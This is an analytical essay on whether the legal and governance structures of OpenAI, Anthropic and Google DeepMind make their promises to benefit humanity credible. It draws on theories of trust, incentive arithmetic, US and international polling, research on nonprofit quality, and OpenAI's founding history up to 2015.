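# Trust in AI companies' claims to act for humanity, and what nonprofit control and other governance structures add to it

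## The promise to benefit humanity and what would make it believable

Three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they work for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. All three are also businesses, or parts of one, that sell AI and need investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted unusual legal structures meant to keep financial interests from taking priority over the mission. A nonprofit appoints the board of OpenAI's business, and at Anthropic a body of trustees without a financial stake elects a majority of the directors. Whether these structures give outsiders a reason to believe the promise depends on what exactly the companies have promised and what could make such a promise believable.

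### The missions in the companies' own words

OpenAI's 2018 charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, repeats the mission but defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could plausibly meet one definition some years before the other. OpenAI attaches no test to either definition and does not define "benefits".

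The charter does contain one specific promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Neither of the other two companies puts anything so definite in its mission. But OpenAI itself judges which rivals are value-aligned, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so outsiders who thought the condition had been met would have little basis for holding OpenAI to its promise.

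OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the mission statements in the tax filings of OpenAI's nonprofit. Every version up to the filing for 2023 contained the word "safe" or "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, has neither. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argued that without safety in the mission it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for it. OpenAI replied that the new words served the same goal. Ebrahim is right about the mission sentence, but other texts matter too. The charter still refers to "safe and beneficial AGI", and in October 2025 OpenAI made separate safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Removing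 the phrase about financial return may be the bigger change, since it was the only part of the mission that dealt with financial incentives. OpenAI's newest statement of purpose, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), adds another standard, that AI should "maximize human empowerment".

Anthropic's mission is in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. In the 2021 version, quoted by Willison (2026), the purpose was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In later versions, which Willison also quotes, the purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI "responsibly" and for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, keeps that purpose. A certificate has legal force that a web page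 lacks, but Anthropic does not specify what "responsibly" requires, how long the long term is, or how to weigh a harm this year against a benefit in thirty years. The purpose is also to *develop* advanced AI, which makes it an awkward guide if the responsible course were to stop. OpenAI's charter is better on this point, because OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it.

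Google DeepMind has the shortest version of the promise, on a page of its website headed *Finding humour in AI*: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." Elsewhere on the site, the company mentions technology that could improve billions of lives. It doesn't define "responsibly" or "benefit", and publishing the statement on a website doesn't by itself bind the company to it.

All three leave "benefit" undefined, without saying compared with what or for whom. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), an advisory group that OpenAI had convened, warned of a world in which "all" too often ends up meaning "some". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubted that people inside the Silicon Valley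 bubble would even ask the right questions about it. The vagueness has a decent defence, because nobody writing in 2018 or 2021 could have listed the decisions that a developer of advanced AI would face in 2026. But it also lets a company sincerely describe nearly every profitable release as a step in its mission, since almost any product that people pay for benefits somebody.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

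People already depend on AI companies without having to believe their motives are good. A business customer counts on OpenAI to keep its service running because OpenAI wants the fees. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished this kind of reliance, which rests on people's habits, fears or interests, from trust, which rests on their good will. Trusting people means accepting that they could do harm and expecting that they will not. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

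Baier's example of a shopkeeper is closer to an AI company. After a poisoning scare, customers can rely on his concern for profit to make him guard the food. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, though Baier adds that this may hold only as long as that wish does not get in the way of his profits. The dispute over AI companies' missions is about that last condition. While safety is profitable, customers can rely on a company's self-interest, and the mission adds nothing that a sensible business would not do anyway. The mission matters when safety would reduce revenue, because customers then have only the company's good will to depend on.

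Baier also holds that one person trusts another with something in particular, and leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. Somebody might trust a company with private conversations but not with the decision of when a model is too dangerous to release.

Not all philosophers accept good will as the mark of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the objections: people trust strangers without supposing any good will in them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Russell Hardin proposed self-interest instead. On his account, trustworthy people make the other side's interests part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. This fits much of commercial life, since a firm that wants customers next year has a reason to treat them well now, but it fits the release of a dangerous AI model badly. The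 people harmed may never have been customers, and one very large gain can be worth more to the company than the relationship. In any case, a company's "good will" is only that of the people running it at the time, who can leave.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or organization that others might trust. Being trustworthy requires at least the competence and willingness to do what others are counting on. Onora O'Neill discussed this difference in the BBC's Reith Lectures. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argued that "a blind rush to place more trust" would not cure a crisis of trust. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust, and that more would have made things worse. O'Neill thinks the proper aim is to trust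 those who are trustworthy and withhold trust from those who are not.

By that standard, a governance structure works if it makes a company more trustworthy or helps outsiders find out whether it is trustworthy. Better survey results would not show that the structure had done either. O'Neill gives little weight to what people tell pollsters when they have no way to opt out, and nobody can opt out of a public harm.

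She also thought that no guarantee is complete. Auditors check the accounts, but then someone has to trust the auditors. Active inquiry has to take the place of a guarantee, and it requires information that people can trace to a source and test, and independent judges with the time and experience to assess it. She considered targets and mass disclosure poor substitutes, because targets distort the work and publishing masses of documents doesn't make readers better informed. Her cases were British hospitals, schools and police forces, where she believed the staff had sound aims and the targets obstructed them. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a single decision is a harder case and probably needs firmer controls than a head teacher does, but her point about checkable information applies equally to it.

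### Why a sincere promise can fail

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, whether or not it is sincere, because the one who made it would lose a lot by breaking it or cannot break it at all. A founder who promises in the first year to put safety ahead of revenue gives up nothing at the time, because there is no revenue. Ten years later, keeping that promise may cost a fortune. By then employees hold shares, investors have set deadlines, and a rival will soon release a similar model whatever the company does. Gioino reports that OpenAI took $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test comes if and when public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition, including from open Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead American companies to rethink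 their guardrails.

The founder may also have changed her mind in good faith. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology. OpenAI's charter has a similar passage about staying at the cutting edge. The argument may well be correct, but anyone who accepts it will tend to count commercial success as progress on the mission, and will then find it hard to notice when the two diverge.

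Binding oneself also has drawbacks. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The last, adaptability, expressly reserves the right to change course, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reported. Altman's example was GPT-2, an early language model, because worries about releasing it turned out to be overblown. This is a fair argument against writing rigid rules before people know much, but someone who simply wanted to be free of a promise would make the same argument. Outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart from the words, so acts that require a leader to give something up are better evidence.

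Some invented numbers make the problem of penalties clearer. Suppose that releasing a certain model would break a company's promise and earn it $10 billion, and that the penalty for the breach is $20 billion. A company that cares only about money compares the gain with the penalty multiplied by *p*, the probability that it will have to pay. The penalty deters only if

*p* × $20 billion ≥ $10 billion, so *p* ≥ 1/2.

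(At exactly one half the company is indifferent.) Someone has to discover the breach, someone with the legal right to sue has to do so, and a court has to agree. Because *p* is the product of the probabilities of these steps, it can fall below one half even when each step is likely. If the chances are 80%, 70% and 80%, *p* is about 45%, the expected penalty is just under $9 billion, and the company still gains from the release. Delay weakens the penalty further. If payment comes five years later and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, $20 billion is worth about $12.4 billion today, and *p* has to reach 81%. If the market grows until the release is worth $30 billion while the penalty stays at $20 billion, no probability is high enough to deter the company, because it would come out $10 billion ahead even if it were certain to pay.

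Baier saw another limit to penalties. Her example is an old-fashioned husband who leaves the children in his wife's care. He suspects that her aims conflict with his own, and counts on her fear of economic hardship and of losing her children. If fear is all he has, he would be wise to leave her no discretion, since she could use any discretion to work against him. As long as he leaves her some, he is still trusting her. Developing advanced AI consists largely of discretionary judgements (is this test result worrying, is this safeguard good enough), so fines could not replace trust in the people who make those judgements.

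An alternative is to give the decision to someone with no financial stake. Take an executive who owns 2% of the company in the example. She gains $200 million from the release and loses $400 million if the company pays the penalty. Both amounts shrink in proportion to her stake, so her threshold is still one half. A trustee who owns nothing neither gains from the release nor loses from the penalty, so his decision depends on considerations the calculation left out. Suppose that each of them would personally give up *h* dollars to prevent the harm that the release would do. If neither expects a penalty, the executive holds back only if *h* is more than $200 million, while the trustee holds back if *h* is anything above zero. Removing the financial stake greatly reduces how much a person has to care about the mission to hold back, but it cannot make him care or understand the model he is judging.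 He may also still want the good opinion of the executives he oversees.

### The legal forms

Companies build these arrangements from a few forms in American law, all of which involve fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a purpose or for someone else's interests. OpenAI borrowed the term for its charter, which says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This states the company's intent clearly, but enforcing it as law would require someone who could go to court on humanity's behalf.

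In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, who owe their duty to the company and its stockholders. Directors have wide freedom in daily business and can spend money on safety if they think it serves the company in the long run. They have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate.

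A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for services, earn a surplus, pay salaries and own a business, but the nondistribution constraint bars it from paying out its surplus to those who run or control it. Its directors are therefore in something like the position of the trustee in the example. But they have no stockholders watching over them, and the public that a charity serves is too scattered to do so. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf and can go to court if one misuses its assets. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both supervise it.

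A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI Group, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the law "expressly permits" directors to balance the three, while its share prospectus tells investors that the company is "required" to. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because directors must weigh all three but no formula sets how much each counts. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board could have considered how Musk's ownership would affect public debate and still sold him the company.

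### Six questions to put to any structure

The arguments above lead to six questions about any arrangement meant to hold a company to its mission. One bad answer can cancel several good ones. For example, even an overseer with full authority over a company cannot stop a release it learns about only afterward.

1. Is the promise specific? Nobody can show that a company has failed to "benefit humanity". A promise to stop competing under a stated condition is at least one that observers could see it break.
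2. Does the decider gain by breaking it? Shares are the obvious case, but a second role can have a similar effect. The critics behind *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) object that almost the same people sit on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and on the board of the business it oversees.
3. Does the overseer learn of a breach in time? Most of what an overseer knows comes from the company. Gadinis expects a stock market listing to help here, because investors ask questions and companies want to be able to answer them.
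4. Can the overseer stop it? A power to block a release removes the gain altogether, so the size and likelihood of a penalty no longer matter. A power to replace directors is slower and less certain. Gadinis told Ortutay that Anthropic's trust cannot determine everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board.
5. Can an outsider enforce it? If the only people with the right to sue are content with the breach, *p* in the example is zero, and the size of the penalty is irrelevant.
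6. Who can change the rules? A promise is only as firm as the procedure for amending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing and concluded that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

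## How far the public trusts AI companies, and whether nonprofit status raises that trust

Most Americans do not trust AI companies or their leaders to handle AI responsibly, although the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. Pollsters variously ask about the technology, the companies and the people who run them, and a governance structure can directly affect trust only in the last two. A nonprofit board won't stop a chatbot from making up facts, and people can find a chatbot useful while expecting its maker to put profit first.

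### Trust in the technology

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

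Surveys disagree on whether Americans expect AI to do more good than harm. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and found that 18% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over ten years, 39% a negative one, and 35% an equal mixture. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports almost the same result from an earlier wave in February and March. In Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), 70% of 1,000 adults surveyed in April expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous autumn. Some of the gap may come from the surveys' wording and subject, since Annenberg offered a middle answer that about a third of people chose, and Just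 Capital's survey was about how corporations deploy AI.

Unlike those two surveys, *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, measured trust itself. Of 1,048 US adults questioned on 6 May 2026, 36% did not trust AI at all, up from 27% in August 2025. Yet the share who reported using chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. This looks like what Baier called reliance, in that people use the tool because it works well enough for an email or a recipe. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that only 21% thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time.

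### Trust in the companies

The largest survey of trust in AI companies is the Anthropic Public Record, which Anthropic (2026) commissioned from the polling firm YouGov. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. State and local government scored 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The margin of sampling error is 0.6 percentage points, and an AI company has no obvious reason to make this number look worse than it is. But the total includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so the other 85% don't necessarily distrust the companies.

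Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans the same broader question for several years, which Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% now answer "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The share fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. The question is only a rough guide to trust in AI developers, because "businesses" includes a bank with a chatbot on its website as well as OpenAI.

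The ranking of institutions also changes with the question. Laughlin subtracted the share of people who said an institution could not be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who said it could. AI companies scored −14, ahead of large technology companies (−18) and the federal government (−28). In Anthropic's survey, AI companies came last, behind the federal government. The most likely explanation is that people trust AI companies more to use AI than to decide how it is developed. If so, the public is most sceptical about the discretion that a mission-driven company asks for.

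For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 a question closer to the mission itself, whether generative AI systems "are designed to operate with the public's best interest". About 29% agreed, 42% disagreed and the rest did neither.

When Anthropic asked what should happen to ensure that AI serves humanity's interest, 47% of respondents included legal liability for harm in their top three choices, and 44% included putting safety ahead of growth. Independent watchdogs with real power came next, at 29%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down.

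There is much less agreement on who should do the checking. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* covers an online survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026, which was not a random sample. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration was the most popular monitor of AI safety, with 23%. An industry coalition had 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and 20% were unsure. (Just Capital attributes the first three figures to daily AI users, but this is probably a slip, because it also reports that 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, against 18% of everyone.)

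### Trust in the leaders

In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had not so much or none. Almost half (45%) had none. Laughlin instead showed people statements about AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that the companies are run by people who are not trustworthy. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement, so a large part of the public apparently has no settled view of the companies' leaders.

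CNBC, a business news channel, and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI at 31%. More than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Common Dreams (2026) listed seven leaders whom more than two-thirds distrusted, including Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

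At least 65% of respondents distrusted each executive in this poll, and the other 35% trusted Nadella, so almost nobody can have answered "don't know" about him. Yet Laughlin found that 73% of adults had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April 2026. Younger people may know the company better, but it seems unlikely that three-quarters of them had formed a judgement of its chief executive. Many were probably expressing a real but general suspicion of AI executives, so the gap between Altman and Amodei is probably weak evidence about either man or how his company is governed.

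### Other countries

Trust varies by country. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research and policy, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Across those countries, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, and 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust in government to regulate AI was lowest in the United States, at 31%, and highest in Singapore, at 81%.

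Laughlin reports that net trust in ChatGPT (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) is +80 in Nigeria, +73 in India, +18 in the United States and +3 in Canada. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated city dwellers, which may inflate the highest scores. Even so, the gaps are very large, and OpenAI's legal structure can't explain them because it is the same company in every country.

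### The argument for distrust

Public distrust could be mistaken. By O'Neill's standard, the poll results matter less than whether people have good grounds for their answers. The argument for distrust is that AI companies' leaders stand to gain money and power whether or not humanity benefits, outsiders cannot check what the companies do, and there is no agreed way to measure progress on the mission. If all this is true, outsiders have no good reason to take the claim to act for humanity on trust. This doesn't mean the leaders are lying, since even a wholly sincere leader would be unable to prove their sincerity.

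The public largely accepts the point about money. In Just Capital's April survey, 72% said that AI benefits shareholders and 32% that it benefits workers. Defenders of the companies can answer that profit is no evidence of bad conduct. Surgeons earn a lot from operations, and most patients are right to trust them. But licensing boards and malpractice law are much of the reason surgeons' high pay is harmless. Defenders can also argue that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be people who worry about the risks. That may be a good reason for a careful person to join the race, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust any particular company, because every competitor can make the same argument. Neither argument addresses power, since even a founder who owned no shares would gain influence over a very important technology.

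Critics have plenty of evidence that AI companies' claims are hard to check. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 76% of respondents said companies are not transparent enough about how they use AI. In August 2026, Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies on nine matters, such as board oversight of AI and data protection. It found that 498 disclosed nothing on any of the nine, and only 10% had a published policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation. The review included OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Salesforce covered all nine.

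The best reply is that AI developers' products are unusually easy to inspect. Most of those 1,002 companies merely use AI, whereas anyone can test a released model, and thousands of researchers and customers do so every day. A model that gives dangerous instructions will soon embarrass its maker. But this reply doesn't cover the decisions made before a release, such as how long to run tests, whose warnings to overrule, and what to tell the board. The mission is supposed to guide those decisions, so the premise still holds in a narrower form, which is that outsiders can see much of what a company releases but very little of the reasoning behind it.

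The lack of an agreed measure is the weakest premise. Medicine and education have no single measure of success, yet people can recognize a negligent doctor or a terrible school. Outsiders can likewise notice when a company drops a safety test it promised, though each company chooses which promises to make.

Some arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain company would really put its mission ahead of profit. Every company of that kind would announce a mission to benefit humanity. Because the announcement is nearly free and hard to test, 90% of the other kind would announce one too. After hearing it, she should put the chance at

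0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 32%.

She has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the company gives up the right to pay out its profits, which every sincere company would do but only 20% of the others would. Her estimate becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%. An act like this is called a costly signal. Outsiders can learn something about a person's aims from it because someone with other aims would be unlikely to do it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the right question about nonprofit status is how many founders without the mission would have accepted the same terms.

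### Contract failure and the case for nonprofits

The classic argument that nonprofits are safer to deal with comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Hansmann argued that to keep an ordinary seller honest, buyers must be able to compare products and prices before they pay, agree clearly with the seller on what they will get, and find out afterwards whether they got it, with some remedy if they didn't. When buyers can't do these things, which Hansmann called contract failure, a profit-seeking firm can charge for good quality and deliver bad.

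Hansmann's leading example was a charity that sends food to hungry people abroad. The donor is buying a meal for a stranger and will never see whether it arrives. The owner of a food-relief company could send nothing and keep the money. The managers of a nonprofit could also send nothing, but the nondistribution constraint stops them from keeping the money, so they have much less reason to. He extended the idea to services such as nursing homes and day care, where the person receiving the care may be unable to judge it or complain. He was more doubtful about hospitals, because the patient's doctor can judge the care.

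The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned this into a formal model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). Managers of a nonprofit can still enjoy a surplus as perks, such as a nicer office or an easier job, but a dollar of perks is worth only *d* dollars of cash to them, where *d* is between 0 and 1. In a simple version, cutting quality saves an amount *S* but hurts the conscience and reputation of the person in charge, which is as bad for him as losing *c* in cash. A for-profit owner cuts quality if *S* > *c*, while a nonprofit manager does so only if *d* × *S* > *c*, so he needs a larger saving before he cuts quality. Suppose a nursing home could save $100,000 by cutting its night staff, with *c* at $50,000 and *d* at 0.3. The owner would make the cut, but the nonprofit manager wouldn't, because the saving is worth only $30,000 to him. If the saving were $200,000, it would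 be worth $60,000 to him and he would make the cut too.

The nonprofit form also has drawbacks. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so it struggles to raise capital quickly, and its managers have less reason to run it efficiently because they can't keep the savings.

### What happens in other industries

People do seem to think better of nonprofits' intentions, but they don't necessarily prefer to deal with them. *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent* (2010), by Jennifer Aaker, Kathleen Vohs and Cassie Mogilner, reports experiments that changed only whether a product appeared to come from a nonprofit or a company, for instance by using Mozilla's ".org" or ".com" address. Participants saw the nonprofit as warmer but less competent, and they were less willing to buy from it. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers added a cue that the nonprofit was credible. Being trustworthy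 takes competence as well as good will, so a nonprofit AI developer might gain public trust in its intentions but lose trust in its ability to keep up.

Whether nonprofits behave better is a separate question, and the best-studied case is nursing homes. Vikram Comondore and colleagues (2009) systematically reviewed 82 studies comparing nonprofit with for-profit homes for the *BMJ*. In 40 studies, all the statistically significant differences favoured nonprofits, and in three they all favoured for-profits. The rest had mixed or unclear results. In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores. Differences in the use of physical restraints and in failings found by inspectors also favoured nonprofits, but could have been due to chance. Because the studies were observational, some of the gap may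 come from differences in the residents and neighbourhoods each type of home serves.

Shin-Yi Chou's *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (2002) tests Hansmann's idea more directly. Chou separated nursing-home residents who had a spouse or child visiting soon after admission from those who did not, reasoning that a visitor can notice neglect. For-profit homes did worse than nonprofits mainly for the residents without visitors. This matches the contract-failure prediction that ownership matters most when nobody is checking on the care.

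The difference in hospitals is smaller. P. J. Devereaux and colleagues (2002) combined 15 studies covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients, and found that adults' risk of death was 2% higher in private for-profit hospitals than in private nonprofit ones (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). That difference amounts to many deaths across a country, but it is of little help to a patient choosing between two hospitals.

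Other findings are less favourable to nonprofits. Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) studied a change in California that made certain poor patients much more profitable to treat. Nonprofit hospitals pursued the money just as for-profit ones did, and only government-owned hospitals did not. Naci Mocan's *Can Consumers Detect Lemons?* (2007) compared parents' ratings of child care centres with those of trained observers and found that parents were poor judges of quality. It also found some evidence that nonprofit centres with very clean reception areas gave worse care in ways parents could not see, which is the behaviour that nonprofit status is supposed to discourage.

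This evidence supports a modest advantage for nonprofits, most visible where the people affected can't judge or complain. It doesn't support the idea that nonprofit status makes an organization indifferent to money.

### Does legal form affect trust in AI companies?

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) found that Americans trusted nonprofits to develop AI about as much as they trusted tech companies in general. For the study, YouGov asked 2,000 American adults in June 2018, when OpenAI was still a plain nonprofit, how much confidence they had in various organizations to develop AI. Each person rated five organizations, chosen at random from 15, with a short description of any that were not well known. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military. Tech companies and non-profit organizations,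 for which OpenAI was the example, both came slightly lower, at 44%. Nonprofits may have had more of an advantage over particular companies, since people trusted each big tech firm less than they trusted "tech companies" as a group, and Facebook came last. But nobody rated the same organization under two labels, so the effect of the nonprofit label alone remains unknown. An experiment could isolate it by giving randomly chosen groups of people the same description of an AI company and varying only its legal form.

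A later survey asked AI researchers a similar question. As *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes, OpenAI announced its move to a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, between the survey of the public and the survey of researchers. Comparing the two surveys doesn't show the effect of that change, because researchers and the public disagree about nearly every institution. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers gave the United Nations 1.74 and the public gave it 1.06, while researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73 and the public gave it 1.56.

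Laughlin reports more recent figures for individual brands, from March and April 2026. Morning Consult asked US adults whether they trusted each brand to do the right thing. The last column gives the change in net trust from April 2025 to April 2026, in percentage points.

| Brand | Legal form of the company behind it | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
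| Gemini | Ordinary company (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ordinary company | 37% | 16% | 47% | −0.6 |
| Meta AI | Ordinary company | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust that elects directors | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |

More people trust than distrust each of the five brands, a more favorable result than in polls about AI companies in general. These figures show no sign that an unusual governance structure raises trust. The two brands with the highest net trust belong to Google and Microsoft, which are ordinary companies and probably lead in large part because people have known their products for decades. Nearly twice as many people trust Anthropic as distrust it, but only about a quarter of adults have any opinion of it.

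OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, in the middle of the period the last column covers. Its net trust fell by 2.2 points over the year, which was less than the fall for Meta AI, even though Meta made no comparable change. Average trust in AI brands started falling after October 2025, but Laughlin connects this with news about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on mental health and privacy. If the restructuring hurt OpenAI's reputation with the general public, the effect is too small to detect.

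This is unsurprising, because people can't give a company credit for a structure they have never heard of. Close to half of American adults have no opinion of OpenAI, and presumably most of the rest couldn't describe its legal form. These polls don't measure the trust of regulators, employees and large investors, who do know about the structure and whose trust matters more for what the company can do.

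### A laboratory that needs outside capital

In one way, contract failure fits AI developers better than it fits nursing homes. Most of the people whom OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions are meant to benefit have no contract with either company, pay nothing, had no say in what they would get, and couldn't tell whether the company had delivered it. They resemble the hungry strangers in Hansmann's example, and Chou's finding about residents without visitors suggests that ownership should matter a lot to them.

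The nondistribution constraint covers much less of an AI laboratory than of a nursing home. A nursing home can fund itself with fees and a mortgage, but training advanced models takes billions of dollars from people who expect a return, and a nonprofit cannot sell them shares. Capitol Weekly's *Public needs more details on OpenAI restructure proposal*, an opinion article, describes how OpenAI originally handled this. It created a for-profit subsidiary, managed by the nonprofit, that took investors' money, capped their profits and had a duty to put the public's interest first. The nonprofit formally remained in charge, but the constraint applied only to the nonprofit, and the subsidiary existed largely to pay investors. The campaign group Public Citizen thought the hybrid had already failed. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* said that since at least November 2023 the combined enterprises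 had clearly been "functioning as a for-profit corporation".

Paying staff in equity widens the gap. In the model above, the nonprofit manager held back because a dollar of surplus was worth only 30 cents to him. An engineer or executive with shares gains money when the company's value rises, so her *d* is close to 1, like an owner's. Such employees also run the safety tests and write the reports that the board reads, so even nonprofit directors with no stake may depend on staff who have one. A laboratory could pay only salaries, as most charities do, but it would be competing for a small number of researchers with companies that offer them far more money.

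The constraint is also weaker when more money is at stake. The studies of nursing homes and hospitals involve temptations of thousands or perhaps millions of dollars. If releasing a model is worth $10 billion, then even a director for whom *d* is one ten-thousandth, who gets only some prestige and better invitations from the company's success, has a $1 million incentive to approve it, which is much more than it took to sway the hospitals in Duggan's study.

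Nonprofit status is also a weaker signal if founders can later undo it. Someone who wants to get rich would hardly ever start a charity that must remain one, but might well start one that can become a company once there is money to be made, since the charity attracts idealistic staff and donations in the meantime. In the earlier example, the outsider's estimate rose to 68% because only 20% of companies without the mission would have accepted the constraint. If 60% of them would accept it because they think they can probably escape it later, her estimate rises only to about 42%.

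## Nonprofit control at OpenAI from 2015 to the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as an ordinary nonprofit with no investors to repay. Within two years its founders were discussing a for-profit arm, and in 2019 they created one controlled by the nonprofit's board. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

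### Founding promises

When Altman first described the project, in May 2015, he ran the startup investor Y Combinator. He wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, so someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world. In June he proposed a board of five, including himself and Musk, and thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on it. Researchers could get rich through shares in Y Combinator's startups, so their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Under that plan, neither the board nor the researchers would have had much money to gain from releasing a dangerous model.

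Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that Altman planned another safeguard in November 2015. The bylaws would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would mention the rule. Musk answered that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

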